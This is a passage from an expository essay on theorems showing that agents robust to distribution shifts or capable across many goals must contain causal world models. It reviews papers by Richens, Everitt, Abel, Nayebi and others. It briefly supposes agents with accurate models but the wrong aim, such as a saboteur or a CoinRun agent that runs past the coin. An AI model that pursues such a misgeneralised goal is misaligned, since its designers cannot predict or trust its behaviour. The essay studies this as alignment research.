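We learn far less from decisions made under ordinary conditions. If a farmer is right to always leave the herd out, that shows only that the usual probability of a flood is below one quarter. The same habit would be right whether a nearby river sometimes floods the meadow or the meadow never floods.

Good performance on one distribution also doesn't show which way causation runs. Suppose 40% of animals are cows and the rest are camels, the background matches the animal 90% of the time, and the photographs are so blurred that only the background is visible. An animal on grass is then a cow with probability 86%, so the best rule is to answer "cow" on grass. Then someone covers all the ground with turf. If herders had been leading each animal to its usual ground, the turf doesn't change which animals are there, and the best answer becomes "camel", which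 is right 60% of the time. If the animals had been choosing places by the ground, the turf attracts cows, and "cow" is still right 86% of the time. The training distribution and the best rule for it are the same in both cases.

Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that adapting to such shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee good performance after every shift, however low its training error.

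### A correct model with the wrong aim

The same paper also proves a converse, that someone with the correct causal model can calculate the best policy for any utility function over its variables after any of these shifts. An approximate model gives policies with correspondingly small regret. A causal model is therefore very useful, but because the same model works for any utility function, having one doesn't determine what an agent will do with it.

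A saboteur who wants the herd to drown always makes the opposite choice from the farmer, but switches at the same value of *q*. An observer who knows each one's aims recovers the same flood probability from both. Similarly, an agent in CoinRun could predict the coin's position perfectly and still run past it.

The theorem therefore can't repair step 3 of the argument under test. It assumes that the agent has low regret after the shifts, measured by a stated utility function. If that is the designers' utility function, the assumption already includes the good behaviour that step 4 was supposed to establish. If it is another function, the agent may have an excellent model but the wrong aim.

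In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) compare three processes that relate models, goals and policies. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model, and their own result recovers the model from a policy and its goals. Each process needs two of these items to find the third, so a recovered model alone does not determine the goal.

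### Later versions of the theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues replace changing environments with changing goals, and allow actions to affect the environment. An agent might have to choose between "this action will work at most *k* times in *n* attempts" and "it will work more than *k* times", and then make the attempts. If the action works 60% of the time and *n* is 100, an optimal agent chooses "more" up to *k* = 59 and "at most" from *k* = 60, which reveals the probability. For an agent whose chance of reaching each goal of up to *n* steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in a recovered probability *P* is at most

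√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the environment fully and never acts at random. The paper also proves that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem.

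An agent needs less causal knowledge to succeed at many goals than to succeed under many shifts. If two features of the environment always change together within one step, the agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It does need to know once someone intervenes on one of them. An agent tested on thousands of goals in one environment might therefore still fail when that environment shifts.

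Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result about shifts to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to agents that act partly at random, though the model recovered from them is less accurate. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems treat an agent as a map from a known task or environment to a policy. In that paper, the agent sees only its own history, so any information it has about the environment must be in its memory.

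*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low regret on average instead of low regret on every goal. The proof treats each test as a bet between two outcomes. If the right bet wins 75% of the time, an average regret of 2% lets the agent choose the wrong bet at most 3% of the time. If the right bet wins 51% of the time, the same regret allows the wrong choice about half the time, so choices on close bets are almost no evidence of what the agent has learned. Even perfect performance on these tests determines only the effects of interventions and not, in general, counterfactuals, such as what would have happened in the same case under another action.

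Nayebi also emphasises that low regret can't force an agent to draw distinctions that the tests never call for.

An agent can be hard to predict even if it has a world model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides an agent's behaviour and derive bounds on what the agent might do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds limit, in theory, what an observer can predict from past behaviour alone.
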